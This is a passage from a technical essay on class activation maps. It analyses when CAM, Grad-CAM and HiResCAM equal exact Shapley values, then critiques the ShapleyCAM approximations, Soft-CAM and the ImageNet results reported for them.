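When position $i$ joins the coalition, the sum gains one term and nothing else changes:

$$U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k^c A_i^k = \frac{M_i^c}{Z}.$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain $S$, so position $i$ adds the same amount whichever positions are already included. The Shapley value averages this amount over all orders in which the positions can be added, so $\phi_i = M_i^c / Z$, which is the CAM entry divided by the number of positions.

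In the "dog" example, the top left position has activations of 4 and 0, and the weights are 3 and 1, so its Shapley value is $(3 \times 4 + 1 \times 0)/4 = 3$. Adding it first raises the logit from 0 to 3, and adding it last raises the logit from 2 to 5. The top right and bottom left positions each get 1, and the bottom right gets 0. The four values add up to the logit, 5.

CAM is exact only if absent positions still count in the mean, so that the head always divides by 4. It would also be reasonable to average only over the positions that are present, with a payoff of 0 when there are none. The Shapley values would then be about 5.53, 0.64, 0.64 and −1.81. They also add up to 5, but the bottom right position, which has no activation, gets a negative value because adding it pulls the average toward 0.

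### Other heads with exact values

The argument didn't need the pooling. In any affine head, position $j$ always adds $\sum_k w_j^{k,c} A_j^k$, even if the weights differ between positions. The weight is also the gradient, so

$$\phi_j = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_j^k}\, A_j^k ,$$

which is the HiResCAM map before any ReLU. Draelos and Carin had already shown that this is what each position adds to the logit. Since the amount is the same in every coalition, it is also the Shapley value. Grad-CAM is guaranteed to match it only if each channel has the same weight at every position, as GAP ensures.

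Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use two investments to explain why a method should multiply the gradient by the input. The first investment of \$100,000 grows by a factor of 1.05, and the second of \$1,000 grows by a factor of 10. The second has the larger gradient, so an extra dollar should go there. But the first accounts for \$105,000 of the final capital, and the second for only \$10,000. CAM's entries are like these dollar amounts, and the channel weights alone are like the growth factors.

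Shapley values have a simple exact form whenever positions don't interact, even if the head isn't affine. The logit is then a constant plus a sum of terms $f_j(A_j)$, each of which depends on one position's activations. Position $j$ adds $f_j(A_j) - f_j(0)$ to every coalition, so this difference is its Shapley value. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek et al., 2020) notes that the same form holds for additive models in general. The gradient may still give the wrong value, as in the earlier example of a score that levels off.

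### How Cai states the result

Cai's paper, which the journal *The Visual Computer* accepted in 2025, reaches CAM by way of an approximation. If $X_S$ is the list of all activations with zeros for the absent positions, a first-order Taylor expansion around the full list $X_D$ gives

$$U(X_S) \approx U(X_D) + U'(X_D)\,(X_S - X_D).$$

Under this approximation, each position's marginal contribution to any coalition is its gradients times its activations. The approximation is exact for an affine head.

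Cai calls a heatmap "game-theoretic" if its entries are the Shapley values, and "content reserved" if it uses a single weight per channel, as Grad-CAM does. A map with both properties is "optimal". Cai's Corollary 1 states that CAM is optimal when it uses the layer before GAP and the payoff is the logit.

A map that is "optimal" under Cai's Theorem 1 needn't give the exact Shapley values of the logit. The theorem also covers Grad-CAM and HiResCAM at the layer before GAP, but it relies on the first-order approximation and doesn't require the rest of the head to be linear. The malware classifier described earlier, for example, has two more layers and a ReLU after its pooling. Its Grad-CAM map still qualifies as optimal because its gradients are equal within each channel. The corollary avoids this problem because it applies only to the logit, and CAM itself requires a linear layer.

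Cai also leaves the factor $Z$ to the rescaling step, so the original CAM entries satisfy efficiency only after division by $Z$.

### Changing one condition at a time

The first condition is that zero stands for an absent position. If some other activations $B_j^k$ do, the value becomes

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k^c\,(A_j^k - B_j^k).$$

Suppose the baseline is 1 in both channels at every position. Each "dog" value then falls by $(3 + 1)/4 = 1$, to 2, 0, 0 and −1. These add up to 1, because the logit with every position absent is now 4. They are the exact Shapley values of a different game, and plain CAM doesn't give them. A baseline that is the same everywhere only shifts the map, so rescaling from the smallest value to the largest gives the same picture as before. But if a ReLU is applied before the rescaling, only the top left position remains.

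Boetius and colleagues call the definition of the payoff a central question in using SHAP values. They fill in absent features from other data and average the resulting predictions. With an affine head, this is equivalent to using the average activations as the baseline, and the credits account for the difference between the logit and its average. A baseline of zero is easier to defend after a ReLU, where zero means that the filter detected nothing, than at the last layer of a Swin transformer, where activations can be positive or negative.

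The second condition is that the payoff is the logit of one fixed class. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026), which defines a similar game on pixels, fixes the class for all coalitions, even when masking changes the predicted label. If the payoff were the largest logit of any class, it would no longer be affine.

Zheng and colleagues' *Shap-CAM* (2022) also treats positions as players, but its payoff is the class probability, which isn't affine either, so CAM's identity doesn't carry over. With "dog" and "cat" as the only classes, the probability of "dog" is 0.5 with every position absent and 0.88 with all of them present, so the Shapley values must sum to 0.38. They are about 0.64, −0.13, −0.13 and 0. The Grad-CAM map for the probability was 0.42, −0.10, −0.10 and 0 before the ReLU. Its signs match those of the Shapley values, but its entries sum to only about 0.2.

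Using the "dog" logit minus the "cat" logit as the payoff still gives an exact explanation of why the network scores "dog" above "cat". This difference is affine, and by the linearity axiom its Shapley values are the "dog" values minus the "cat" values: 4, −1, −1 and 0, which add up to 2. ReST, Cai's combination of the logit and the log probability, isn't affine. Cai used it in all the experiments except the one that compares payoffs, so Corollary 1 doesn't cover most of the maps that were evaluated.

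The linear layer's bias is less of a problem. If the bias for "dog" were 1, the logit would be 6 and the map's entries would still add up to 5. This satisfies efficiency, which requires the entries to add up to the payoff with all positions minus the payoff with none, here 6 − 1 = 5. Spreading the bias evenly would make the map add up to 6, but it would also give 0.25 to the bottom right position, which never changes the payoff. Leaving the bias out of the map is therefore correct, and a careful report would print it next to the map.

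The last condition is that the map comes from the layer just before the pooling. Grad-CAM can differ from the Shapley values if the map is taken just one ReLU earlier. In the earlier example, the maps before that ReLU contain some values of −2, which the ReLU turns into zeros. Because a ReLU acts on each number separately, the positions still don't interact, and their Shapley values are still 3, 1, 1 and 0. HiResCAM also gives these numbers, but Grad-CAM gives 0.5, 0.125, 0.125 and −0.625, so the error here comes entirely from averaging the gradients.

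Between the last convolution and the ReLU, a real ResNet normalises the activations and adds the block's input, so an activation of zero before these steps may not be zero after them. HiResCAM is then no longer guaranteed to be exact. But the positions still don't interact, so zeroing each one separately and measuring the fall in the logit gives its exact Shapley value.

If another convolution with a ReLU follows the chosen layer, positions can interact. Suppose two neighbouring positions each have an activation of 2, and a later filter adds them, subtracts 3 and applies a ReLU. The output is 1 when both positions are present and 0 when either is missing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. Gradient times activation gives each position 2, for a total of four times the output. Shapley values for nonlinear heads like this one have to be approximated.

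A similar condition appears in research on graph neural networks, which classify networks of connected nodes such as molecules. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) treats the input nodes as players and requires the pooling and the output layer to be linear. The output is then a sum of one term per node, and each term depends only on the nodes in that node's receptive field. Nodes within a receptive field can interact, but many combinations of nodes have no joint effect, so the exact method can skip them. CAM's game is simpler because its players are positions in the feature map after the convolutions, and each term depends on only one position.

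The quickest way to test a head without analysing it is to check whether the signed, unrescaled map sums to the logit once the bias is added. This catches a wrong layer or a missing factor, but a map with the right total can still divide it badly between positions, as XGrad-CAM did in the earlier two-position example. A stricter test uses a property that Ancona and colleagues call Sensitivity-n, which requires the credits of any $n$ features to sum to the change in the output when all of them are set to zero. They tested it on 100 random subsets of each size. In the position game, an exact map from an additive head must pass for every subset, apart from rounding errors, so even one clear failure shows that something is wrong.

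### ReLU, rescaling and the axioms

CAM divided by $Z$ satisfies all four axioms, but the displayed map usually doesn't, because of the ReLU. The ReLU preserves symmetry and the dummy axiom, since equal values stay equal and zero stays zero. It breaks efficiency whenever some position has a negative value, as in the "cat" map, where the total rose from 3 to 4. It also breaks linearity. After the ReLU, subtracting the "cat" map from the "dog" map gives 3 at the top left position instead of 4.

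Cai uses the Shapley value to argue that the ReLU should come after the sum over channels, as in Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, not before it, as in LayerCAM. The reason is that a positive Shapley value means a position raised the payoff. This is a good argument against other placements, but it justifies the ReLU only as a way to display positive credits. Cai also suggests that the map before the ReLU is the real explanation.

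Rescaling a map to run from 0 to 1 can break the dummy axiom, because it subtracts the smallest value from every position. The signed "cat" values of −1, 2, 2 and 0 become 0, 1, 1 and 0.33, so the bottom right position appears to support "cat", although adding it to any coalition leaves the score unchanged. Plotting the signed values on a colour scale with a fixed colour for zero avoids this.

### Several other methods give the same numbers

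A critic could accept everything so far and still object to the name. When positions don't interact and the head is affine, almost any sensible way of assigning credit gives the same result. Take the top left position in the "dog" example:

| Method | Calculation | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion: set the position to zero and measure the drop | 5 − 2 | 3 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 | 3 |
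| Integrated Gradients: average the gradient on a straight path from zero, then multiply by the activation | 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 | 3 |
| Shapley value: average the marginal contribution over all orders | average of 3, 3, 3, ... | 3 |

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* proves this agreement in general for linear models without a constant term. The methods it covers include a simple form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards through the network and splits it at each layer. Ancona and colleagues proved that the five methods they studied all satisfy Sensitivity-n for every $n$ only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task, and that the methods are then equivalent. They also found that a shallow classifier of film reviews came close to behaving linearly, with each word contributing almost independently of the others.

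The least core, another rule from game theory, gives the same numbers as CAM in the "dog" game, just as the Shapley value does. *Seeing Through Distractions* uses this rule, which divides credit so that the largest shortfall of any coalition is as small as possible. A coalition's shortfall is how much less its members receive in total than the coalition could earn on its own. In the "dog" game, 3, 1, 1 and 0 is the only division that leaves no coalition short, so it is the least-core division.

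The objection seems right as far as it goes. The identity doesn't show that CAM averages over coalitions in any interesting sense, since each location contributes the same amount to every coalition. CAM could equally be called an occlusion map, and Draelos and Carin reached the same formula without the Shapley value, by comparing the last layer to a regression.

By the identity, the credit CAM gives each position is exactly how much that position adds to the class's logit, compared with having zero activation there. Users can therefore add up the credits in a region to get the region's exact contribution, and they can subtract one class's map from another's. Neither operation is reliable for an arbitrary heatmap.

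The agreement between methods also makes the numbers harder to dispute. Someone who prefers occlusion to the Shapley value, or doesn't care about the symmetry axiom, still gets 3, 1, 1 and 0. To reject these numbers, they would have to object to the players, the baseline or the payoff. Choosing the Shapley value as the target matters only when positions interact, because the methods then give different numbers.

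### Soft-CAM, a map that is part of the prediction

Most researchers compute a heatmap after training, and then have to ask whether the head meets the conditions. Djoumessi and Berens (2025), in *Soft-CAM*, designed the head so that the prediction comes from the map. They remove the pooling and replace the final linear layer with a 1 by 1 convolution, which applies the same weights at every position and produces one evidence map $E^c$ for each class. The network then averages each map to get the logit and applies softmax:

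$$E_j^c = b^c + \sum_k w_k^c A_j^k, \qquad y^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_j E_j^c .$$

The evidence map is CAM plus the bias at every position, so subtracting the bias and dividing by $Z$ gives the Shapley values.

For ResNet-50, this change only swaps the order of averaging and weighting, so copying the weights of an ordinary ResNet-50 into the new head would not change any prediction. Djoumessi and Berens trained the two versions separately on three medical tasks. Both reached 89.9% accuracy in detecting diabetic eye disease on photographs of the retina and 99.4% in detecting deposits called drusen on retinal scans. For pneumonia on chest X-rays, the original was slightly more accurate, at 95.3% against 94.2%. That gap must come from training, since the two heads can represent the same functions.

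The change to VGG-16 is more substantial. Its fully connected layers normally combine information from the whole grid, but as 1 by 1 convolutions they process each position separately. The averaging comes last, so positions can't interact in the new head, even if it keeps the ReLUs between its layers. The credits are therefore exact, although the head isn't affine and Grad-CAM might not recover them. Accuracy rose from 90.7% to 91.5% on the retinal photographs and from 95.2% to 95.7% on the X-rays, and stayed the same on the scans.

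Because the map is part of the network, training can also shape it. The sparse version of Soft-CAM adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values in the evidence maps, which pushes weak evidence towards zero. Training with this penalty produces a different model that relies on fewer positions, and the map is still exact for that model.

The table shows results for ResNet-50. Precision is the share of the 15 hottest patches that overlap with regions clinicians annotated. Deletion is the deletion-curve score described earlier, and lower is better.

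| Map | Retinal photos: precision | Deletion | Retinal scans: precision | Deletion | X-rays: precision | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Soft-CAM | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Sparse Soft-CAM | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

The penalty made a large difference on the retinal scans. The gap between Grad-CAM and plain Soft-CAM (0.15 against 0.46) is harder to interpret. With the same weights, the two maps at the layer before GAP would differ only in the ReLU and constants, so a gap this large probably comes from the separate training runs, the choice of layer or the processing of the maps.

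On the retinal photographs, both Soft-CAM maps had worse deletion scores than guided backpropagation, although they contain exactly the numbers that the network averages. The deletion test hides pixels, while the guarantee applies to positions in the feature maps, which are only 16 by 16 for a 512 by 512 pixel image.

*HarsanyiNet* (2023) describes a network that computes the Shapley values of the input features themselves in a single forward pass. Its internal units represent Harsanyi interactions, the effects that a group of features has only when all its members are present. The output is a weighted sum of these units, and the Shapley value splits each interaction equally among the members of its group. HarsanyiNet therefore allows players to interact and represents their interactions explicitly, whereas Soft-CAM gets exact values by preventing positions from interacting after the feature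 maps.

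## Approximating the Shapley value when the head is not linear

When the head lets positions interact, exact Shapley values generally depend on its output for every coalition of positions, and even a 7 by 7 grid has too many coalitions to evaluate. Cai avoids this by replacing the head with a simple polynomial that approximates it near the photograph's activations. The polynomial's Shapley values have a short formula, but they are close to the head's only if the polynomial still matches the head when many positions are missing.

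The technique comes from In-Run Data Shapley, a method for sharing credit among training examples. Cai applied it to heatmaps in a preprint. The journal version is *Shapley value-based class activation mapping for improved explainability in neural networks* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

### HiResCAM as a first-order approximation

As before, $X_D$ is the list of all activations, and $X_S$ is the same list with zeros for the positions outside the coalition $S$. Let $X_j$ keep only the activations of position $j$. The first-order expansion described earlier treats the head as affine, so position $j$ adds the same amount to every coalition:

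$$\phi_j \approx U'(X_D)\,X_j = \sum_k \frac{\partial U}{\partial A_j^k}\, A_j^k .$$

This is the HiResCAM map before the ReLU. It uses the gradient at the full photograph, whereas the Shapley value adds each position to coalitions that contain, on average, half of the other positions. This difference does not matter if the head is affine, but otherwise the approximation can be badly wrong.

Suppose a layer has one channel and two positions, and the head multiplies the two activations, $y = x_1x_2$. If the activations are 2 and 3, the score is 6 with both positions present and 0 if either is missing, so each position has a Shapley value of 3. The gradients are 3 and 2, so HiResCAM credits each position with the whole score, $2 \times 3 = 6$ and $3 \times 2 = 6$, for a total of 12.

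These credits satisfy efficiency only in the approximated game. The approximating function is $6 + 3(x_1 - 2) + 2(x_2 - 3)$, which equals −6 when both activations are zero, so the credits sum to $6 - (-6) = 12$. The real head outputs 0 at that point, so its Shapley values sum to $6 - 0 = 6$.

### Averaging as a preference

Cai's first theorem also covers Grad-CAM, but it only shows that Grad-CAM averages these first-order weights over each channel. In the example the average gradient is 2.5, so Grad-CAM gives 5 and 7.5. The two positions make the same difference to every coalition, so the symmetry axiom requires equal credit. Grad-CAM violates this axiom, while HiResCAM credits the positions equally but gives each twice its Shapley value.

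The averaging also changes the total, here from 12 to 12.5. It raises a channel's total if the gradients tend to be larger where the activations are smaller, and lowers it in the opposite case. Averaging has no effect in the layer just before GAP.

Cai argues for the "content reserved" property, a single weight per channel, because gradients can be noisy or vanish, while feature maps reliably keep the layout of the photograph. Cai concludes that a heatmap should preserve as much of the feature maps as possible, but acknowledges that this may sacrifice the Shapley value. None of the four axioms requires or favours a single weight per channel, so the property is a preference about heatmaps.

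Averaging the gradients could still be sensible. If the gradients at 49 positions were one true weight plus independent noise, averaging would cut the noise to a seventh. But if the head treats the positions differently, as in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' masked network, averaging removes real differences between them. Cai doesn't measure how much of the variation in real gradients is noise.

### The second-order correction

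ShapleyCAM adds the next term of the expansion. It uses the Hessian $H$, the table of second derivatives, which describes how each gradient changes as each activation changes:

$$U(X_S) \approx U(X_D) + U'(X_D)(X_S - X_D) + \tfrac{1}{2}(X_S - X_D)^\top H\,(X_S - X_D).$$

When position $j$ joins, the last term changes by

$$(X_S - X_D)^\top H X_j + \tfrac{1}{2}X_j^\top H X_j .$$

This amount does depend on the coalition. Cai averages it by counting the coalitions of each size, but there is a quicker way. In a random order, every other position has an even chance of arriving before $j$, so the average of $X_S$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(X_D - X_j)$. Substituting this gives

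$$\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{2}(X_D - X_j) - X_D\Bigr)^\top H X_j + \tfrac{1}{2}X_j^\top H X_j = -\tfrac{1}{2}X_D^\top H X_j ,$$

and therefore

$$\phi_j \approx \Bigl(U'(X_D) - \tfrac{1}{2}X_D^\top H\Bigr) X_j .$$

For $y = x_1x_2$, the Hessian has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere, so $X_D^\top H$ is (3, 2). Subtracting half of this from the gradients leaves weights of 1.5 and 1, which give the exact Shapley values, $2 \times 1.5 = 3$ and $3 \times 1 = 3$. The formula is exact for any payoff that is a polynomial of degree two or less in the activations.

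Cai defines three methods with these weights. ShapleyCAM-H multiplies each activation by its own weight, as HiResCAM does. ShapleyCAM averages the weights over each channel, like Grad-CAM, and ShapleyCAM-E sets negative products to zero before adding up the channels. So outside the layer before GAP, the method called ShapleyCAM doesn't return the values that Cai derived. In the example it averages 1.5 and 1 and gives 2.5 and 3.75. (It is also unrelated to *Shap-CAM*, which estimates Shapley values without gradients.)

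The formula needs only the product of the Hessian with $X_D$, which software can compute with one extra backward pass, without building the full Hessian. For ResNet-50, whose last feature maps contain about 100,000 activations, the full Hessian would have about 10 billion entries. With ResNet-50, ShapleyCAM took 40 minutes to process the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, Grad-CAM took 30 minutes, and Score-CAM took more than 32 hours. The pytorch_grad_cam library now includes ShapleyCAM.

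### Interactions among three or more positions

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) helps show where the approximation fails. It splits a network's output into the independent effect of each variable and the Harsanyi interactions of groups of variables, which HarsanyiNet also uses. Attribution methods differ in how they divide these interactions. The Shapley value splits each one equally among the group's members, while occlusion gives all of it to every member.

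Suppose the payoff is the product of $d$ activations and equals $p$. Each position's Shapley value is then $p/d$. Gradient times activation and occlusion both give each position $p$, and Cai's second-order formula gives $(3-d)p/2$.

| Positions in the product | Shapley value | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50$p$ | $p$ | 0.50$p$ |
| 3 | 0.33$p$ | $p$ | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25$p$ | $p$ | −0.50$p$ |
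| 5 | 0.20$p$ | $p$ | −1.00$p$ |

The correction removes the error for pairs and halves it for triples. For groups of four, it reverses the error's sign without changing its size, and for larger groups it increases the error. A real head contains a mixture of interactions among groups of different sizes, so the second-order values are not guaranteed to be closer to the Shapley values than the first-order ones.

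Deng and colleagues illustrate their scheme with a classifier of study rooms whose score is $3 \times \text{book} + 2 \times \text{desk} \times \text{lamp} \times \text{book}$, where each object is present (1) or absent (0). With all three present, the score is 5, and the Shapley values are about 3.67 for the book and 0.67 each for the desk and the lamp. The first-order formula gives 5, 2 and 2, for a total of 9. The second-order formula gives 3 for the book and 0 for both the desk and the lamp.

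### Heads made of ReLUs

Most convolutional heads consist of affine layers and ReLUs rather than products. Suppose the head is $y = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 4)$ and both activations are 3. The score is 2 with both positions and 0 with only one, so each position has a Shapley value of 1. Around (3, 3) the head is $x_1 + x_2 - 4$, so both gradients are 1, and HiResCAM and Grad-CAM both assign 3 to each position. The second derivatives are all zero, so ShapleyCAM's second-order correction is zero and every version of ShapleyCAM also assigns 3 to each position.

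The approximating function keeps the same slope below the threshold and reaches −4 when both activations are zero. The total to share is therefore $2 - (-4) = 6$, three times the real total. The activations interact only through the threshold, and the derivatives at (3, 3) do not reflect that interaction.

The same is true of every head built from affine layers, ReLUs and max pooling, because each logit is piecewise linear and its Hessian is zero except at the kinks, where it doesn't exist. Deng and colleagues say in a footnote that Taylor expansion doesn't apply to ReLU networks for this reason, and suggest studying softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, to gain some insight. Replacing the ReLU with softplus in the example gives first-order values of 2.64 each and second-order values of 1.70, against exact Shapley values of 1.05. The second-order terms capture some of the interaction, but much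 of the error remains.

Integrated Gradients handles both examples correctly because it averages the gradient along a straight path from zero and therefore crosses the threshold.

| Method | $x_1x_2$ at (2, 3) | Total | $\max(0, x_1+x_2-4)$ at (3, 3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 3, 3 | 6 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| HiResCAM | 6, 6 | 12 | 3, 3 | 6 |
| Grad-CAM | 5, 7.5 | 12.5 | 3, 3 | 6 |
| ShapleyCAM-H | 3, 3 | 6 | 3, 3 | 6 |
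| ShapleyCAM | 2.5, 3.75 | 6.25 | 3, 3 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3, 3 | 6 | 1, 1 | 2 |

Integrated Gradients doesn't always equal the Shapley value. With activations of 5 and 1 in the second head, it gives 1.67 and 0.33, while the Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5. Its values still add up to the change in the score, because they use the average slope along the path. It needs a forward and backward pass through the head for each step along the path, perhaps a few dozen in all. For a head with ReLUs, that seems a better use of computation than computing a Hessian that is zero.

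### How Deng and colleagues and GRALIS classify Grad-CAM

Deng and colleagues analyse Grad-CAM before its ReLU, treating every activation as a separate variable. They describe it as replacing the network with a linear model of the pooled feature maps and multiplying each activation by its gradient in that model. They rate 14 methods on three principles: a method should cover nearly all of the network's output, give no credit to unrelated variables, and distribute each effect in full. Grad-CAM fails the first because a linear model leaves out interactions, but it passes the other two. The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients pass all three.

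The passes are less reassuring than they look because they concern the linear stand-in. In the earlier example with activations of 1 and 5, Grad-CAM gave most of the credit, 2.5, to the right-hand position, which had no effect on the real network's score. The 2.5 is a proper share of the stand-in's score, which depends on the mean of the feature map and therefore on both positions.

Interactions affect gradient-based credits because Grad-CAM and HiResCAM take their gradients at the full photograph, where the interactions are active. This is why HiResCAM counted the interaction in $x_1x_2$ twice.

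Deng and colleagues tested seven of their formulas numerically, though not the one for Grad-CAM. On a small network with smooth activation functions, first- and second-order terms alone reproduced the Shapley values with an average error of 1.18%. This gives only limited support to ShapleyCAM because their baseline was the input plus random noise. Approximating the network with a polynomial is much easier over that distance than it would be if whole positions dropped to zero.

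Fanale (2026), in *GRALIS*, instead sorts methods by whether their credits are linear in the model. Fanale proves that any method meeting the paper's linearity and continuity conditions can be written as a weighted sum, or integral, of elementary contributions. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and some forms of LIME belong to this class.

Standard Grad-CAM falls outside the class because of its final ReLU. Reversing the sign of the model should turn a credit of 3 into −3, but the ReLU turns it into 0. HiResCAM is excluded for the same reason when it keeps its ReLU. Fanale includes GradCAM-lin, a version of Grad-CAM without the ReLU, and regards the ReLU as useful for display but not required by any axiom.

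This agrees with the earlier finding that the ReLU breaks the linearity axiom, but membership in the class is little evidence that a method is close to the Shapley value. GradCAM-lin still averages its gradients. Fanale describes it as a summary of the first-order Taylor expansion, but the first-order term for each position is its HiResCAM value. For $x_1x_2$, the HiResCAM values are 6 and 6, while GradCAM-lin gives 5 and 7.5.

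GRALIS is also the name of Fanale's own method, which combines Shapley weights with integrated gradients. It too departs from the Shapley value when variables interact. With equal emphasis on all coalitions, it gives credits of 1.5 and 1.5 for $x_1x_2$, which add up to half of the correct total. Fanale derives that for a product of $d$ variables, the credits add up to exactly $1/d$ of the effect. Cai has no comparable result for the error of ShapleyCAM.

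### ReST and the source of the correction

If logits in a ReLU network have no curvature, ShapleyCAM should equal Grad-CAM on most of the networks that Cai tested. It doesn't, because Cai's payoff is ReST (Residual Softmax Target-Class), the sum $y^c + \ln P_c$ introduced earlier. The softmax in the second term is curved even if the logits are not. By the chain rule, the Hessian of the payoff has two parts,

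$$H = J^\top \frac{\partial^2 U}{\partial y^2}\, J + \sum_{k}\frac{\partial U}{\partial y^{k}}\, H^{k},$$

where $J$ holds the gradients of all the logits, $H^{k}$ is the Hessian of the logit for class $k$, and the sum runs over classes. In a ReLU network every $H^{k}$ is zero away from the kinks, so the whole correction comes from the softmax. It then contains no information about interactions inside the head. It describes only how the classes compete for probability.

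Cai's reasons for ReST have nothing to do with the Hessian. They are the problems with logit and probability maps described earlier, and the fact that the logarithm of the probability matches the loss used in training. Before the ReLU, the first-order map is

$$E_c^{\text{ReST}} = E_c + \sum_{c' \neq c} P_{c'}\,(E_c - E_{c'}),$$

where $E_c$ is the Grad-CAM map for the logit. The price is a payoff that is hard to interpret. An entry in a logit map is an amount of logit, but an entry in a ReST map is a mixture of logit and log probability, in equal proportions that Cai chose.

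The "dog" example has GAP and a linear layer, so its logits are affine and the softmax is the only nonlinear step. The logits were 5 for "dog" and 3 for "cat". Only eight coalitions matter, so the exact Shapley values for ReST are easy to compute and compare with both approximations.

| | Top left | Each neighbour | Bottom right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order (Grad-CAM and HiResCAM) | 3.48 | 0.88 | 0 | 5.24 |
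| Second order (ShapleyCAM) | 3.90 | 0.78 | 0 | 5.45 |
| Exact Shapley value | 4.31 | 0.63 | 0 | 5.57 |

The correction removes about half of the error. Each neighbour falls from 25% of the top left value to 20%, compared with an exact figure of 15%, so the map becomes slightly more concentrated.

The correction is much less useful when the network is confident. If every activation were five times as large, the logits would be 25 and 15, and the probability of "dog" would be about 0.99995. The exact value at the top left would be 20.2, but both approximations would give 15.0. Without the top left position, "cat" would win by 10 logits, so that position matters a lot to the log probability. But the Hessian is computed at the full photograph, where the softmax is almost flat, so the correction is close to zero.

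### What Cai's experiments measured

Cai tested the methods on all 50,000 validation images with 12 networks: four ResNets, ResNeXt-50, VGG-16, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNet-V2 and four sizes of Swin. Every method, including Grad-CAM, used ReST. The table shows ADCC, in percent, at the layer before average pooling for some of the networks. The random maps weight each channel by a random number between −1 and 1.

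| Network | Random weights | Grad-CAM | ShapleyCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 45.36 | 77.10 | 77.22 |
| ResNet-50 | 48.77 | 78.64 | 78.77 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 46.12 | 76.49 | 76.64 |
| VGG-16 | 46.40 | 78.14 | 78.25 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 49.52 | 80.64 | 80.70 |
| Swin-T | 45.42 | 75.14 | 75.19 |

ShapleyCAM beat Grad-CAM on all 12 networks, so the advantage is probably not due to chance. But it was never more than 0.15 points, while both methods were more than 25 points ahead of random weights. Cai takes the improvement to confirm the second-order approximation. One would expect gains this small if the correction nearly disappears for confident predictions.

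Most of the gain came from lower heat, which matters given the known weaknesses of ADCC. On ResNet-18, ShapleyCAM's maps had slightly less heat than Grad-CAM's (38.68% against 38.84%) and were slightly more coherent, while the Average Drop hardly changed (18.71% against 18.73%). By the ADCC formula, the lower heat accounts for about 70% of the gain and the Average Drop for about 5%. The correction made the maps a little tighter, as in the "dog" example, but did not preserve noticeably more of the class probability.

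Changing the payoff had a larger effect than adding the Hessian. Cai compared payoffs on ResNet-18 and reported an ADCC of 77.80 for the plain logit, 76.38 for the probability and 77.22 for ReST. The ReST row is labelled Grad-CAM, which scored 77.10 in the main results, but its figures match ShapleyCAM's. The ordinary Grad-CAM map for the logit therefore had the best ADCC on ResNet-18. That map contains exact Shapley values before its ReLU, so it needs no correction.

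ReST did better on the other measures. Its Average Drop was 18.71%, against 30.20% for the logit, and it raised the class probability on 33.92% of images, against 23.72%. But its maps had 40% more heat, which reveals more of the photograph and tends to improve both scores, so the evidence that ReST gives better explanations is weak.

### HiResCAM and Grad-CAM at the last convolution

HiResCAM and Grad-CAM can differ at the last convolution, so Cai's results there give some indication of what Grad-CAM's gradient averaging does in practice. Increase in Confidence and Average Drop in Deletion are the scores described earlier, and higher is better for all three.

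| Network | Method | ADCC | Increase in Confidence | Average Drop in Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | HiResCAM | 77.12 | 30.48 | 49.39 |
| | Grad-CAM | 76.94 | 31.92 | 51.07 |
| ResNet-101 | HiResCAM | 78.14 | 38.22 | 36.89 |
| | Grad-CAM | 77.78 | 39.38 | 37.56 |
| MobileNet-V2 | HiResCAM | 74.85 | 36.10 | 55.59 |
| | Grad-CAM | 75.83 | 33.84 | 51.55 |

On the other ResNets and ResNeXt-50, as in the first two rows, HiResCAM does better on ADCC and Grad-CAM does better on the other scores. On MobileNet-V2 the results are reversed. In all these networks, the method with less heat did better on ADCC and the method with more heat did better on the rest. So the comparison may reflect little more than how much of the photograph each map reveals, and we can't tell from it whether averaging the gradients helps.

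The second-order term made a larger difference on EfficientNet-B0, which uses the smooth activation function SiLU instead of ReLU, so its logits can have curvature at the last convolution. ShapleyCAM-H had an ADCC of 80.74 on this network, compared with 80.32 for HiResCAM, while the gains on the ReLU networks were 0.17 or less. But its maps were again smaller and its other scores were worse, with an Average Drop of 21.14% compared with HiResCAM's 19.25%.

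On VGG-16, HiResCAM's ADCC was 78.39 at the layer before the average pooling but only 48.62 at the last convolution, not far above the 41.91 for random weights. Cai describes the first of these layers as the ReLU after the last convolution, but a ReLU alone can't change a HiResCAM map. Where its input is positive, it leaves the activation and the gradient unchanged, and elsewhere their product is zero both before and after the ReLU. The likely cause is the max pooling that follows in VGG-16. If the better result comes from the pooled maps, the worse one comes from a finer grid on which only the largest activation in each 2 by 2 block receives a gradient. The same credits would then appear as scattered dots, and a photograph masked this way is hard to classify. The score would have fallen by 30 points even though each block received the same credit.

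### Self-attention

The hardest test was on Swin transformers, where self-attention lies between the feature maps and the score. The logits there are curved functions of the feature maps, so their Hessian is nonzero. The table gives ADCC in percent.

| Network | Random weights | HiResCAM | ShapleyCAM-H | Grad-CAM | ShapleyCAM | ShapleyCAM-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 46.54 | 24.62 | 43.08 | 28.99 | 40.63 | 65.70 |
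| Swin-S | 49.21 | 22.54 | 39.48 | 35.16 | 49.03 | 68.81 |
| Swin-B | 48.24 | 24.14 | 39.21 | 27.44 | 48.44 | 66.97 |
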